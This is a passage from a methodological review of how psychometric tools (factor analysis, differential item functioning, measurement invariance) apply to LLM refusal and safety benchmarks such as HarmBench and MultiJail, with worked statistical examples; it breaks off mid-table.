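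Averaging these benchmarks therefore cancels out part of what they have in common. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that a higher score meant more refusals on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96.

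The other two factors fit their names less well. Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse. This factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). Contextual harm combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. Only these two of the eight benchmarks are scored by matching phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Only three of the five benchmarks meant to test refusals of harmful requests ended up on the strictness factor, so a benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it measures.

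Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about counting three factors and treat only "at least two" as robust, because different criteria for choosing the number disagreed. An analysis of individual prompts gave a similar result. A second dimension greatly improved predictions for new models, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. The researchers also describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, and say that further research would have to validate the names.

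*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found no such link between refusing harmful and harmless requests. Across 21 open-weight models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with the rate of unsafe answers to harmful ones. If stricter models refused more of both, the correlation would be strongly negative. With 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.46 and 0.41, so chance alone probably does not explain the conflict.

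But the two studies counted different things. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded a failure only when the answer contained unsafe content, so a harmless answer to a harmful request counted as safe, just as a refusal did. Their pool also included models that handle both kinds of request badly, which weakens the negative correlation. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Several other models gave almost no unsafe answers, which left little variation in unsafe answers for refusal rates to explain.

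Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, yet pushing the model along any of them made it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. This is evidence about how one model produces refusals. Finding out whether many models differ along one dimension requires comparing the models with each other.

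### Does one benchmark measure one tendency?

The eight-benchmark study assumed that each benchmark measures a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 398 HarmBench prompts and 81 models, using published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. An answer passed only if two language-model judges both gave it the top safety score, and 67% passed. Three other HELM datasets on harmful requests were unsuitable because models passed 92% to 94% of the items.

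This analysis used HarmBench's three kinds of prompt: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that embedded the request in a longer context and 100 that asked for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted various formulas to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. The version with three dimensions gives each model a separate strictness for each kind of prompt.

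Log-loss measures how accurate the predictions are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to what the model actually did, so lower is better. The best formula with one dimension scored 0.322, and the one with three scored 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the right outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven dimensions, one for each subject area such as cybercrime or misinformation, scored 0.255, hardly better than the version with three.

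A single score may still be good enough for a rough ranking on HarmBench. Giving every answer the same 67% chance of passing would score about 0.63. The best one-dimensional formula achieves more than four fifths of the improvement that three dimensions make over that baseline, though part of this gain comes from knowing which prompts are difficult.

In the audit, the two-parameter formula with one dimension scored 0.470, much worse than the Rasch model's 0.330. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter formula in which every prompt has the same value of a, so the two-parameter formula should fit the data used for estimation at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted those data worse, which probably means the fitting program missed the best solution. The 0.470 is therefore weak evidence about whether refusal is one trait, and the exact size of the advantage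 for three dimensions is less certain than the reported decimals suggest.

The evidence against a single dimension does not depend on that fit. With Rasch models alone, going from one dimension to three lowered log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. A simpler check of the correlations between prompts, without an item response formula, also showed more than one dimension.

Copyright prompts differ most clearly from the others. Strictness on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with strictness on requests in context, but at only 0.451 with strictness on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that memorization explains the weaker correlation, since a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends heavily on whether it has memorized it. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics may pass without having any tendency to refuse the request. Responses to copyright requests were also the least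 consistent in Larsen's repeated tests.

Without the copyright prompts, separate scores for direct requests and requests in context still predicted outcomes better than a single score, though by a smaller margin than before (log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293). The advantage appeared in all five random divisions of the data, but the typical probability given to the right outcome rose by only about one percentage point. Stewart and colleagues say this supports some structure beyond a single tendency but does not establish two distinct traits.

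Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful prompts in ten languages, covering 18 categories of harm. They tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models, with most models run at four settings of randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times.

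Factor analysis gives each dimension an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation that dimension explains. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, above the minimum ratio of 3 that Zhang and colleagues had set for using a single scale. On XSafety, another multilingual set of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

They also checked whether answers to different prompts were still correlated after allowing for strictness. Answers to weapons prompts would be, for instance, if models had a separate tendency to refuse requests about weapons. The remaining correlations averaged 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, far below the usual warning level of 0.2. The choice of formula also made little difference, as strictness estimates from the Rasch and two-parameter versions correlated at 0.977.

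### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Prompts | Respondents | Answers per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Eight benchmarks, including harmless requests and truthfulness | 134 models | 1 | At least two dimensions |
| Stewart and colleagues | HarmBench, a quarter of it about copyright | 81 models | 1 | More than one dimension |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiJail, 18 categories of harm | 61 configurations of 16 models | 10 | Close to one dimension |
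| Zhang and colleagues | XSafety, 14 categories of harm | 53 configurations | 1 | Borderline |

The mix of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. None of MultiJail's 18 categories covers copyright. On HarmBench, removing the copyright prompts reduced the advantage of extra dimensions from 0.064 to 0.015, although the two comparisons used different one-dimensional formulas. The eight benchmarks cover an even wider range, including truthfulness. Strictness may behave like one trait across requests for drugs, weapons and fraud, but not when prompts depend on memory, context or factual accuracy.

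The choice of models also affects which dimensions appear, because a trait on which models hardly differ cannot show up as one. Sixteen of the 61 configurations in the MultiJail study were versions of xAI's Grok. Harmful prompts succeeded against them 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, compared with at most 11.8% for any other family. If one large family is lenient on most subjects, its answers alone can make scores in different categories correlate across models.

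The 61 configurations are also far from independent respondents. Different randomness settings of the same model differed in strictness by only 0.044 units on average, while different models with similar raw scores differed by 0.465. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one setting per model, and the strictness ranking barely changed. But the results they list for that check do not include a new eigenvalue ratio, so the check does not show that a single dimension still fits the data once the near-duplicates are removed.

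Repeated answers make a common trait easier to see. When Zhang and colleagues simulated data with only one trait, the main dimension accounted for 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. They collected only one answer per prompt on XSafety, which could explain part of the lower ratio there. Random noise explains the HarmBench result less well, because it makes hidden answers harder to predict but should not make predictions improve when the formula separates copyright from other requests.

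The studies also measured different things. An eigenvalue ratio shows whether one dimension is much larger than the next, while log-loss on hidden answers shows whether further dimensions improve prediction at all. A small extra dimension can help even when one dominates. For example, the correlations that Stewart and colleagues report between their three kinds of strictness on HarmBench give an eigenvalue ratio of about 3.9. That would pass the threshold of 3 used for MultiJail, even though three dimensions predict HarmBench answers better than one. This ratio is only illustrative, because it is calculated from three estimated traits instead of the answers themselves.

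Together, the studies support a broad tendency to refuse that covers many kinds of directly harmful request, but not one score for everything in safety benchmarks. Applying the same test to the same models on both HarmBench and MultiJail would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts, but no study has done this yet.

### Which strictness should models share?

A prompt-by-prompt comparison needs models that are equally strict, and the number of traits decides what "equally strict" means.

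Suppose a benchmark has 300 dangerous requests and 100 copyright requests. Model A refuses 240 of the dangerous ones and 20 of the copyright ones. Model B refuses 210 and 50. Each refuses 260 of the 400, so their overall refusal rates are equal. Given those equal rates, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would make B look unexpectedly strict on copyright and A unexpectedly strict on danger. These differences would appear even if the prompts had no peculiar wording or translation errors, because the total combines two tendencies on which the models differ in opposite directions.

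Matching models separately on dangerous requests and on copyright removes this problem. Stewart and colleagues found that most differences they had flagged between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models disappeared when they matched the models within each kind of prompt.

But matching models within one subject can also hide value differences. If models A and B treat copyright differently across many wordings and settings, that may be a value difference, and comparing only models that are equally strict on copyright would miss it. Researchers who match this way therefore need to report each model's strictness on that subject as a separate result.

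## How are prompts found on which equally strict models differ?

A prompt shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally strict models from different groups have different chances of refusing it. The groups are usually developers or families of related models, because two single models that each answer a prompt once can only agree or disagree on it. A group can also be a way of setting up the prompt. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026) analyzes five open-weight models and treats 6,005 combinations of prompt settings, such as the order of the answer options, as groups.

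### Gaps in averages and gaps on a prompt

Dorans and Holland stress in *DIF Detection and Description* (1992) that DIF is distinct from impact, which is the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose two developers each have 30 models, sorted into three bands by overall strictness, and all 60 models answer the same prompt.

| Strictness band | Developer 1 refuses | Developer 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
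| Low | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| High | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| All models | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Developer 1's models refuse the prompt 20 points more often, but within each band the two developers' rates are the same (20%, 50% and 80%). The whole gap arises because Developer 1 has more strict models, so this is impact without DIF.

DIF can also occur without a gap in averages. In *Checking Equity*, Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017) simulated a test on which two groups had identical distributions of total scores, although some items were biased against one group. In real data from a biology test, they found a significant gap in total scores but no biased items. Comparing totals can therefore miss biased items or suggest bias where there is none.

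DIF arises when responses to an item also depend on a second trait and the groups differ on that trait. For refusals, the second trait could be a reaction to one word or greater strictness about one subject. A flag alone doesn't show which it is, or whether the item is faulty. For example, on a Czech admission test for medical school, women did better than equally able men on an item about childhood illnesses, and the faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about these illnesses.

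### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The most common test for DIF compares the groups within each band and then pools the comparisons. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced it in disease research in 1959, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test items.

In band k, let A and B be the numbers of group 1 models that refuse and comply, C and D the same numbers for group 2, and N the total. The odds ratio in that band is (A × D)/(B × C), which is 1 if both groups have the same odds of refusing. The common odds ratio over all bands is

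α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ).

Take a prompt answered by ten models per group in each of three bands.

| Band | Group 1 refuses | Group 2 refuses | Odds ratio | A × D/N | B × C/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| High | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3.86 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 | | 5.05 | 1.55 |

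The common odds ratio is 5.05/1.55 ≈ 3.26. At the same level of strictness, a model from group 1 has about three times the odds of refusing this prompt.

A significance test then checks whether chance could produce such a gap. In the low band, 6 of the 20 models refuse, so if the group made no difference, 3 of those refusals would be expected from group 1. The expected numbers in the other two bands are 5.5 and 8, which makes 16.5 in total, while group 1 actually has 20. The test statistic is

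χ² = (ΣAₖ − ΣEₖ)² / ΣVₖ,

where E is the expected number of refusals from group 1 and V is its variance under chance. The variances here add up to 3.25, so χ² = 3.5²/3.25 ≈ 3.77. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the prompt just misses it. A common correction for small samples shrinks the difference of 3.5 by 0.5 before squaring and lowers χ² to 2.77.

A 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1 to 11, so the data are compatible with anything from no DIF to a very large amount. If twice as many models answered in the same proportions, the odds ratio would stay at 3.26, but χ² would rise to 7.7, well past the threshold.

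### When the gap depends on strictness

In the worked example, group 1 refuses more often in every band, and the three odds ratios are similar, a pattern called uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the gap changes with strictness and may reverse.

Suppose 2, 5 and 8 out of ten group 1 models refuse the prompt in the low, middle and high strictness bands, while 5 out of ten group 2 models refuse it in each band. Refusals rise with strictness in group 1 but not in group 2. The common odds ratio is still exactly 1, because the gap in the low band cancels the opposite gap in the high band.

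Logistic regression can separate the two kinds of DIF. It models the log of the odds of refusing as

log-odds(refuse) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G),

where θ is the model's strictness and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, only strictness matters. If only β₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform. A β₃ other than zero means that the gap widens, narrows or reverses as strictness rises. Researchers test this by fitting the formula with and without the terms for the group and checking whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Because the formula uses each model's own strictness, it also avoids treating everything within a broad band as equal.

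### From odds ratios to effect-size classes

With enough respondents, even trivial differences become significant. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, therefore sorts items by size as well as significance. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, set out the rules. They convert the odds ratio to a scale called delta,

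Δ = −2.35 × ln(α),

and assign each item to a class.

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Δ is at most 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 | Negligible |
| B | Neither A nor C | Medium |
| C | Δ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly larger than 1 | Large |

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5 in either direction, and a delta of 1.5 to about 1.9. The prompt in the worked example has a delta of −2.78, nearly twice the minimum size for class C, but it belongs in class A because it isn't significantly different from zero. With few models, a prompt can be classed as negligible just because there isn't enough data. The rule for class C is demanding even in ordinary testing. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that it often misses DIF in large samples.

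Testing many prompts also produces false flags. If 398 prompts have no differential item functioning (DIF) and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the tests will flag about 20 by chance. Martinková and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flags that are false.

### Choosing the anchor items

All these tests need a measure of strictness that is free of DIF, but the measure usually comes from the same prompts being tested. If many of those prompts draw extra refusals from one group, that group looks stricter than it is, and the remaining prompts seem to draw too few refusals from it. Researchers therefore need anchor items, which are prompts they assume work the same way in both groups.

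The assumption can't be avoided. For example, on four of six prompts with equal discrimination, the log-odds of refusing might be one unit higher for developer 1's average model than for developer 2's, with no gap on the other two. Developer 1's models could be one unit stricter and refuse the last two prompts less than expected, or both developers' models could be equally strict and developer 1's could refuse the first four more than expected. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers.

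*DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general case. Here β is the difference in average strictness between the groups, aⱼ is the discrimination of prompt j, and γⱼ is its DIF. Adding any number c to β and subtracting aⱼ × c from every γⱼ leaves the predictions unchanged, so more data cannot show which β and γⱼ are right.

The answers alone can't show which version is correct, so most methods assume that the majority of items have no DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the version with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. In the six-prompt example the sums are 2 and 4, and the version with the smaller sum is the one in which developer 1's models are stricter. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to find the version where a few items have most of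 the DIF. This leads to the same choice here, with an index of 0.67 against 0.33.

Another approach, called purification, starts with all the items and removes the suspicious ones. NAEP, the US government's national program of school tests, first matches students on their total scores and flags items in class C. It then recalculates the totals without the flagged items and tests the items again, adding a flagged item back to the total only while testing that item. Other versions repeat the cycle until two rounds in a row flag the same items.

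Zwick's review found that purification helps when most DIF runs in one direction but can make DIF harder to detect when it is balanced between the groups. The review still recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown. Chen and colleagues point out that the final significance tests don't account for the uncertainty in choosing the anchors, so the tests' error rates aren't guaranteed.

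The majority assumption is more plausible for school tests than for refusal benchmarks, because experts write and review school test items to measure one subject. HarmBench has about three times as many dangerous requests as copyright requests, so if two developers differ on copyright, a majority rule will flag the copyright prompts as the odd ones. If the proportions were reversed, the same rule could flag the dangerous requests instead, even with the same models. Strobl and colleagues recommend looking at the other positions where the two groups' items line up well, since several such positions can reveal clusters of items that measure different things.

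### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

In the second half of their audit, Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench for DIF, using the same 398 prompts and 81 models. Only two developers had at least eight models, OpenAI with 21 and Anthropic with 11. A model passes a prompt by giving a safe answer, usually a refusal. The average pass rates were close, at 86.6% for OpenAI's models and 88.9% for Anthropic's.

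Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three strictness bands and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for each prompt. They also ran a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the estimates stable when a small group answers almost unanimously. The regression had no term for a gap that changes with strictness (non-uniform DIF), so neither test was well suited to finding one. They did not purify the matching score, because it is unclear whether anchor selection works with so few models.

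The cutoffs come from 5,000 tables of answers simulated from the fitted item response model, in which the developer made no difference. The DIF test was repeated on each table with the real developer labels. Each prompt's looser cutoff is the value that its DIF statistic exceeded in 5% of the tables. The strict cutoff is the value that the largest statistic for any prompt in a table exceeded in 5% of the tables. If the simulation is realistic and there is no DIF, there is a 95% chance that no prompt exceeds the strict cutoff.

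| Models matched on | Prompts | Strict cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel | Strict cutoff, logistic | Looser cutoff, Mantel-Haenszel | Expected by chance at looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 13 | 17 | 94 | 20 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 | 27 | 10 |
| Requests in context | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

When models were matched on a single overall score, 13 prompts passed the strict cutoff. When they were matched separately for each type of request, only one did. The same change reduced the number of prompts flagged by the logistic test from 17 to 2. The remaining prompts differ between the two tests. The first test flags a request in context, while the logistic test flags two direct requests.

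Matching by type removed most of the strongest differences but only about half of the flags at the looser cutoff, which fell from 94 to 50. The remaining 50 are still two and a half times the 20 expected by chance.

Some of the excess may come from treating related models as separate respondents. The pool includes three dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without extended reasoning. If one of these models reacts unusually to a prompt, its near-copies probably react the same way. The simulations don't include this resemblance, so their cutoffs may be too low. Stewart and colleagues warn that clustering within developers may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

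A further analysis split HarmBench into its seven subject areas and matched models within each. Two cybercrime prompts passed the strict Mantel-Haenszel cutoff, and four passed the logistic one. The only other prompt flagged was a misinformation prompt in the logistic test. Cybercrime is therefore the obvious place to look for differences on particular prompts, but the evidence is weak because each subject has a 5% risk of a false alarm. With seven independent subjects, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

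A second comparison covered 48 closed models, which users reach only through a company's service, and 33 open-weight models. The closed models passed 77.6% of prompts on average and the open ones 50.7%. Despite this 27-point gap, the strict cutoff flagged no prompts in either test, whether the models were matched by a single overall score, by request type or by subject. There was therefore no strong sign that particular prompts worked differently for the two groups. The looser cutoff flagged 41 prompts under the single score, about twice the number expected by chance, so weaker DIF may still be present.

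### Why the HarmBench flags disappeared

Stewart and colleagues give two possible explanations for the drop from 13 flags to one. The first is that the single score mixes several tendencies, so matching on it paired models that differed in the relevant one, and matching within request types corrected this.

The second reading is that the developers really differ on some subjects and the closer matching hides it. Suppose Anthropic's models were one unit stricter than OpenAI's on every copyright prompt and equally strict on everything else. Matching models on the single score would then show DIF on the copyright prompts. If the models were matched on copyright strictness instead, the difference would appear only as a gap between the developers' average strictness on copyright.

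The indeterminacy that Chen and colleagues describe also arises within a single subject. If models differ by a constant amount across all the copyright prompts, that difference can count as DIF on each prompt or as a difference in copyright strictness, and the models' answers are the same either way. Stewart and colleagues therefore say that their results do not rule out genuine differences between developers.

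The two readings also overlap. Mixing several tendencies into one score produces DIF between developers only if their models have different profiles across those tendencies, so an aggregation effect implies that the groups differ in something besides overall strictness. That difference may not concern refusing. On copyright, it could instead reflect differences in memorization.

Poor matching could also have added to the flags under the single score. If Stewart and colleagues formed the bands with their one-dimensional two-parameter formula, which predicted poorly, some models in the same band may not have been equally strict.

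### A check with larger groups

It is hard to judge how well the tests work with only 11 models in one group. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used far more respondents, comparing chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question chemistry test and with more than 4,800 people on a 40-question university entrance exam. Six chatbots each took both tests 20 times, which gave 120 sets of answers per test, but these hardly count as 120 independent respondents.

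Zeinfeld and colleagues then ran a placebo test, replacing the chatbots with a random sample of people 50 times for each exam, so any flag was false. The logistic test flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions that barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. They therefore recommend excluding questions with such low discrimination before looking for DIF.

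In their own counts for the entrance exam, the Mantel-Haenszel test produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests. That is about 3%, below the 5% that its significance level allows, although they describe the test as noisy.

On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, they disagree about which group the question favors. Random error would not do that, so one method's labels are probably reversed. The raw scores suggest that the Mantel-Haenszel labels are the wrong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel results list the sixth chemistry question as favoring chatbots, but 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered it correctly, although the two groups did about equally well overall. Comparing the direction of each flag with the raw rates is an easy way to catch such a mistake, and it works just as well for refusals.

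### DIF and near-tied rankings

DIF on individual prompts could matter little if it averages out over a benchmark. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using right and wrong answers on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They had between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark and compared five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

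They first adjusted for the models' abilities, using between 8 and 128 dimensions and no information about family. For each question, they then estimated how far each family's results still differed from the average across families, and measured DIF as the gap between the highest and lowest family. They kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, preserving the original mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

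To avoid choosing questions to suit the models being ranked, they divided the models into two halves by publisher. They used one half to select the questions and ranked the other half on them, then swapped the halves. Dropping half the questions will reorder some models anyway, so they also made 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix for comparison.

Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapped places in the overall rankings. Models that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often.

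| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs reversed, low-DIF questions | Near-tied pairs reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two nearly tied models predicted their order on the low-DIF questions hardly better than chance. WinoGrande is the exception, since random selections of questions reversed just as many pairs of models as the low-DIF selection did.

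Differences between families explain only part of the extra reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places more often than under random selection, by about 10 points on the first four benchmarks. For pairs from different families, the excess was another 7 to 18 points higher. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced the total excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, but the pattern remained. No family gained consistently from the low-DIF questions across the benchmarks, so the result doesn't mean that existing rankings systematically favor one family.

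The DIF was partly reproducible. When the models were split in half, 31.5% to 38.5% of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This was after adjusting for many dimensions of ability, so measuring ability with a crude single score is unlikely to explain all of the DIF, although Zheng and Yang acknowledge that some differences in ability may remain. Nobody has identified what the high-DIF questions have in common. Two language models labeled 250 pairs of high-DIF and ordinary questions without knowing which was which, and none of the ten yes-or-no features they checked reliably distinguished the two groups.

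Zheng and Yang did not study refusals, so their percentages may not carry over, and they do not present the low-DIF half as a better test. But the same caution applies to refusals, because a different selection of prompts could easily reverse a lead of one percentage point on HarmBench. That lead amounts to four prompts, and the looser cutoff flagged 94 prompts on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed after matching on the single score.

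## When are refusal scores from different languages or developers on the same scale?

Matching models on strictness works only if a given strictness score means the same thing in both groups. If a model refuses more of a benchmark's requests in English than in Swahili, it may be stricter in English, but the translation may also have softened the requests, or the judge may miss refusals in Swahili. Scores from the two languages are on the same scale only if the benchmark has measurement invariance, meaning that its scores relate to strictness in the same way in both languages.

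Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition, which William Meredith published in 1993. Applied to refusals, it requires that

P(answers | strictness, group) = P(answers | strictness).

Refusal scores from two groups, such as two languages or two developers, are on the same scale only if equally strict models are equally likely to refuse any given prompt, whichever group they belong to. This condition is called measurement invariance. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. Sühr and colleagues warn that invariance can't be taken for granted even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

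### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists split this condition into levels. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, set them out for questionnaires, using a model that assumes a hidden quantity behind each answer. For refusals, this would be a pull toward refusing:

pull = λ × θ + noise.

Here θ is the model's strictness, and the loading λ is how strongly strictness affects its response to this prompt. The model refuses if the pull exceeds the prompt's threshold, t. Each level requires more of these quantities to be equal across groups.

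| Level | What must be equal | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which prompts belong to which trait | Structure, such as whether copyright forms a separate tendency in both languages |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations, such as whether newer models are stricter in both languages |
| Scalar | Also the thresholds | Average strictness, with a complication for yes/no answers |
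| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Raw refusal rates |

To test the levels, researchers first fit a model in which the groups share only the structure. They then set the loadings, thresholds and noise equal across groups, one after another, and check each time whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain.

With yes/no answers, two of the steps merge. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the chance of refusing is

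P(refuse) = Φ((λθ − t)/s),

where Φ converts a distance from the threshold into a probability, much as the logistic function does. Multiplying λ, t and s by the same number changes nothing. Any difference in loadings between two languages can therefore pass for a difference in noise and thresholds, so forcing the loadings to be equal never worsens the fit. That leaves three stages: configural, scalar and strict.

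The formula also connects these levels to item response theory. A prompt's difficulty is t/λ, and its discrimination is proportional to λ/s. For yes/no answers, strict invariance therefore means that each prompt has the same difficulty and discrimination in every group, which is equivalent to no DIF.

### Is strict invariance too demanding?

Many methodologists treat the strict level as optional, which makes sense when scores are continuous, because extra noise spreads the scores out without changing their average. Tse and colleagues reviewed 31 articles and found that 58% stopped testing before the strict level.

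Noise changes a model's average refusal rate because each answer is scored yes or no. Suppose a model's pull toward refusing a prompt is typically one unit above the threshold for refusal. It refuses 84% of the time with a noise level of 1, and 75% with a noise level of 1.5. If the pull is typically one unit below the threshold, the same increase in noise raises refusals from 16% to 25%. Models that answer less consistently in one language would therefore seem less strict in that language on a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, and stricter on a benchmark of harmless ones.

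Tse and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average on the trait and equal loadings and thresholds, but made up to three of ten items noisier in one group. Comparing raw averages of yes/no items produced a false difference in up to 18.2% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. Comparing the estimated trait produced one in up to 30.1% of tests if the researcher had stopped at the scalar level. The error rate was about 5% when the fitted model let the noisy items differ between groups and held the rest equal.

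The 30.1% probably overstates the problem for refusals. In two of the three simulated data sets, all the yes/no items had the same difficulty, and in the third their difficulties were close together. Refusal benchmarks usually include prompts of more varied difficulty, which give more information about how two groups' scales line up because the distances between prompts can be compared across the scales. The warning about raw averages applies whether or not the prompts vary in difficulty.

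Full invariance is also often unattainable, especially across many languages. Researchers usually settle for partial invariance: they treat most prompts as working the same way across groups, let the rest differ, and compare estimated strictness instead of raw refusal rates. Tse and colleagues did this for seven questions on whether crying is helpful. One question worked differently for men and women, so they let it differ and compared the groups using the other six. The search for items that work differently can go wrong when there are many of them.

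Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe methods that don't require items to function identically across groups. One assumes that every item may differ slightly between groups and that most differences are close to zero. Another, called alignment, searches for the scale on which the differences form the simplest pattern. Both rely on assumptions about the differences that the answers alone can't confirm.

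### An artifact that no invariance test can find

Suppose a model refuses three prompts 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in English. In Swahili, some feature of the set-up doubles the odds of refusing each prompt, so the rates become 33%, 67% and 89%. Under the Rasch formula, a model that was 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) stricter in Swahili would produce the same rates. Both explanations fit equally well no matter how many answers researchers collect, and the benchmark passes every test of invariance.

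Chen and colleagues describe an indeterminacy in which either a shift in a group's average strictness or shifts on its prompts can explain the same scores. In the extreme case, an artifact is the same on all prompts, so it can be attributed entirely to average strictness and leaves no differential item functioning (DIF) to find.

An artifact that affects most prompts is nearly as bad, because a method that relies on DIF being rare will flag the few clean prompts instead of the affected ones. Wallin and Huang show that a badly chosen anchor can cause the same reversal. In their example, three of five items are free of DIF and the other two have shifts of 0.6 and 0.8. Using the item with the 0.8 shift as the anchor makes it look clean, gives each of the three DIF-free items a false shift of −0.8, and raises the group's average by 0.8.

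Differences between prompts don't depend on the choice of scale. If Swahili raises refusals of one prompt by 0.8 more than it raises refusals of another, that difference is 0.8 on any scale. But it doesn't show which of the two prompts causes the difference.

Many real artifacts affect some prompts enough more than others to be detectable as differential item functioning (DIF). For example, a judge might catch every refusal but wrongly label 10% of other answers as refusals in one language. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 14.5%, which roughly triples the odds of refusal, while the measured rate for a prompt with a true rate of 95% would hardly change. This error would show up as DIF on rarely refused prompts, but a benchmark where models refuse nearly everything may have too few of those prompts to reveal it.

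Stewart and colleagues' comparison of developers on HarmBench has the same limit. They found almost no strong DIF after matching by type of request, which is consistent with models that differ only in strictness, but also with an artifact that shifted every prompt equally. They note that any bias in the two language models that judged the answers carries over into their table. If those judges detected one developer's style of refusing more readily on every prompt, that developer's models would look stricter.

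Researchers therefore need something beyond the table of answers, such as prompts they have independent reason to trust, human labels in both languages, or an experiment that removes the suspected artifact.

### Separating models, prompts and languages in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues' study of MultiJail is the most detailed attempt to put refusals from different languages on one scale. Each of the 315 prompts appears in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe. Both scores require a refusal, though a 4 allows some general information.

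In the notation used here, their formula is

P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

| Symbol | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | The model's strictness in English |
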